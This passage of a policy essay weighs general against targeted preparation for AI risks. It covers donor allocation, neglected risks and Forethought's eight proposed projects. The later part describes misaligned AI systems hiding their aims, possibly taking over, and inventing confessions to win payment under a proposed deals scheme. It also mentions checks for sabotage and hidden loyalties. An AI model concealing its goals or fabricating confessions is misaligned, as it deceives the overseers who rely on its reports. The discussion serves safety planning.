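Money a government holds in reserve is a flexible investment of this kind, because the government can spend it on targeted work once a new problem has a name. The reserve is worth much less if what the government then needs takes three years to make. The report also suggests that planning for the hardest scenarios tends to produce tools that work in easier ones. The UK's influenza plan, which assumed a far deadlier disease than Covid-19, is a counterexample.

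### Who else is working on it, and who is asking?

The model gives the best split for everyone's combined spending, so a single donor should rarely copy it. Suppose the best share for general work is 31%, and the rest of the world puts 10% of its spending there. A foundation that controls 5% of the total should then give all of its money to general work, which would raise the overall share only to about 15%. If the rest of the world were already putting 40% into general work, the foundation should give everything to targeted work.

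It is hard to say whether general or targeted preparation is more neglected. Governments spend enormous sums on broad general capacities such as schools, courts and civil services, but very little of that money helps them act faster or become better informed about AI. Attention to named problems is also uneven. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents in the AI Risk Repository, compared with 7% for risks from interacting AI systems and 3% for AI welfare. When the Delphi experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, the most popular choice, cyberattacks and weapons, appeared in only 27% of the answers. A donor may therefore find neglected work in both general and targeted preparation.

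The right mixture also depends on who is doing the work. A government has to deal with crises it did not prepare for, so it needs more general capacity than a charity that has chosen to work on pandemics. A virologist who retrains as an expert on institutions gives up most of the expertise that made her useful. For her, c might be close to zero, even if general work is the best use of someone else's career.

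Unusually, some of the targeted work that AI developers do also helps with many other problems. The same model can help people write malware, spread disinformation and design weapons. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on the model itself, such as alignment training, filters and protection against theft, could reduce all of these risks. Protection against theft might also help with an unforeseen danger, since a company can withdraw a model only while nobody else has a copy.

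The Delphi experts gave developers and governments the main responsibility for nearly every risk, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. But Saeri and colleagues worry that competition could weaken developers' precautions while developers press governments for looser rules, so that developers and governments both fail at once. Outside funders may do the most good by paying for work that neither group has much reason to do.

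### Forethought's eight projects

Reliability tracking and AI for macrostrategy are both on Forethought's list of eight projects it would like people to start, which is ordered roughly by its enthusiasm for them. Forethought does not sort the projects into general and targeted work, but most are fairly easy to place in one category or the other.

| Project | Kind of preparation |
|---|---|
| Independent tests of AI character | Between the two |
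| AI for macrostrategy | General |
| Checks of AI models for sabotage and hidden loyalties | Targeted, mainly at seizures of power |
| Deals with misaligned AI systems | Targeted at AI takeover |
| Tools for collective reasoning | General |
| Tools for coordination | General |
| An institute for space governance | Targeted at space |
| A coalition of machine learning researchers | Between the two |

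Three of the eight projects are general, three are targeted and two fall in between. These counts don't show how money would be divided, because the list contains no budgets and the projects would differ greatly in cost. Forethought also chose projects that readers might not have thought of, and left out respirators and most conventional alignment research, which already have other supporters. The list is consistent with the foundation example as a guide to where extra effort should go, but it isn't a plan for the whole world's spending.

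Forethought does not estimate u or c. Its arguments mostly concern timing and neglect. For example, machine learning researchers will largely lose their influence to automation, and they have so far made little organised use of that influence. The space industry spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small independent institute could make a difference.

Some of the targeted projects are also more general than they look. The proposal for deals with AI systems addresses a period when a system has aims of its own but cannot yet take over. If nobody discovers those aims, its successors might take over. Forethought wants an independent organisation to offer such a system something it values in return for admitting its aims and helping with alignment. The organisation would first have to earn trust by never lying to AI systems and by publicly keeping small bargains. It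 would hold money for them in escrow and find ways to make the agreements legally binding.

Offering an AI system money to confess doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the system wants or how it went wrong. Forethought would also offer a safe haven to AI systems that report wrongdoing by their developers or by other AI systems, which might reveal a danger nobody had thought of. But a system that expects to win later has little reason to accept the money, and one that wants it has an incentive to make up a confession.

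One of the tools for collective reasoning is an AI "chief of staff" that manages a person's work and appointments. Forethought expects such assistants to become common within a year or two anyway. It wants to build one that helps people act on their considered values before less scrupulously designed ones take over the market. A developer can test whether people use the assistant and whether they later regret the decisions they made with it.

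Forethought's staff do not fully agree on which projects belong near the top, or in what order. Forethought is working on both AI character and space governance, but it is much less confident that space matters yet, because space might become important only late in an intelligence explosion. It has therefore started with a six-month space fellowship for three full-time scholars, supported by one or two other staff. If they conclude that space can wait, finding that out will have taken two to two and a half person-years.
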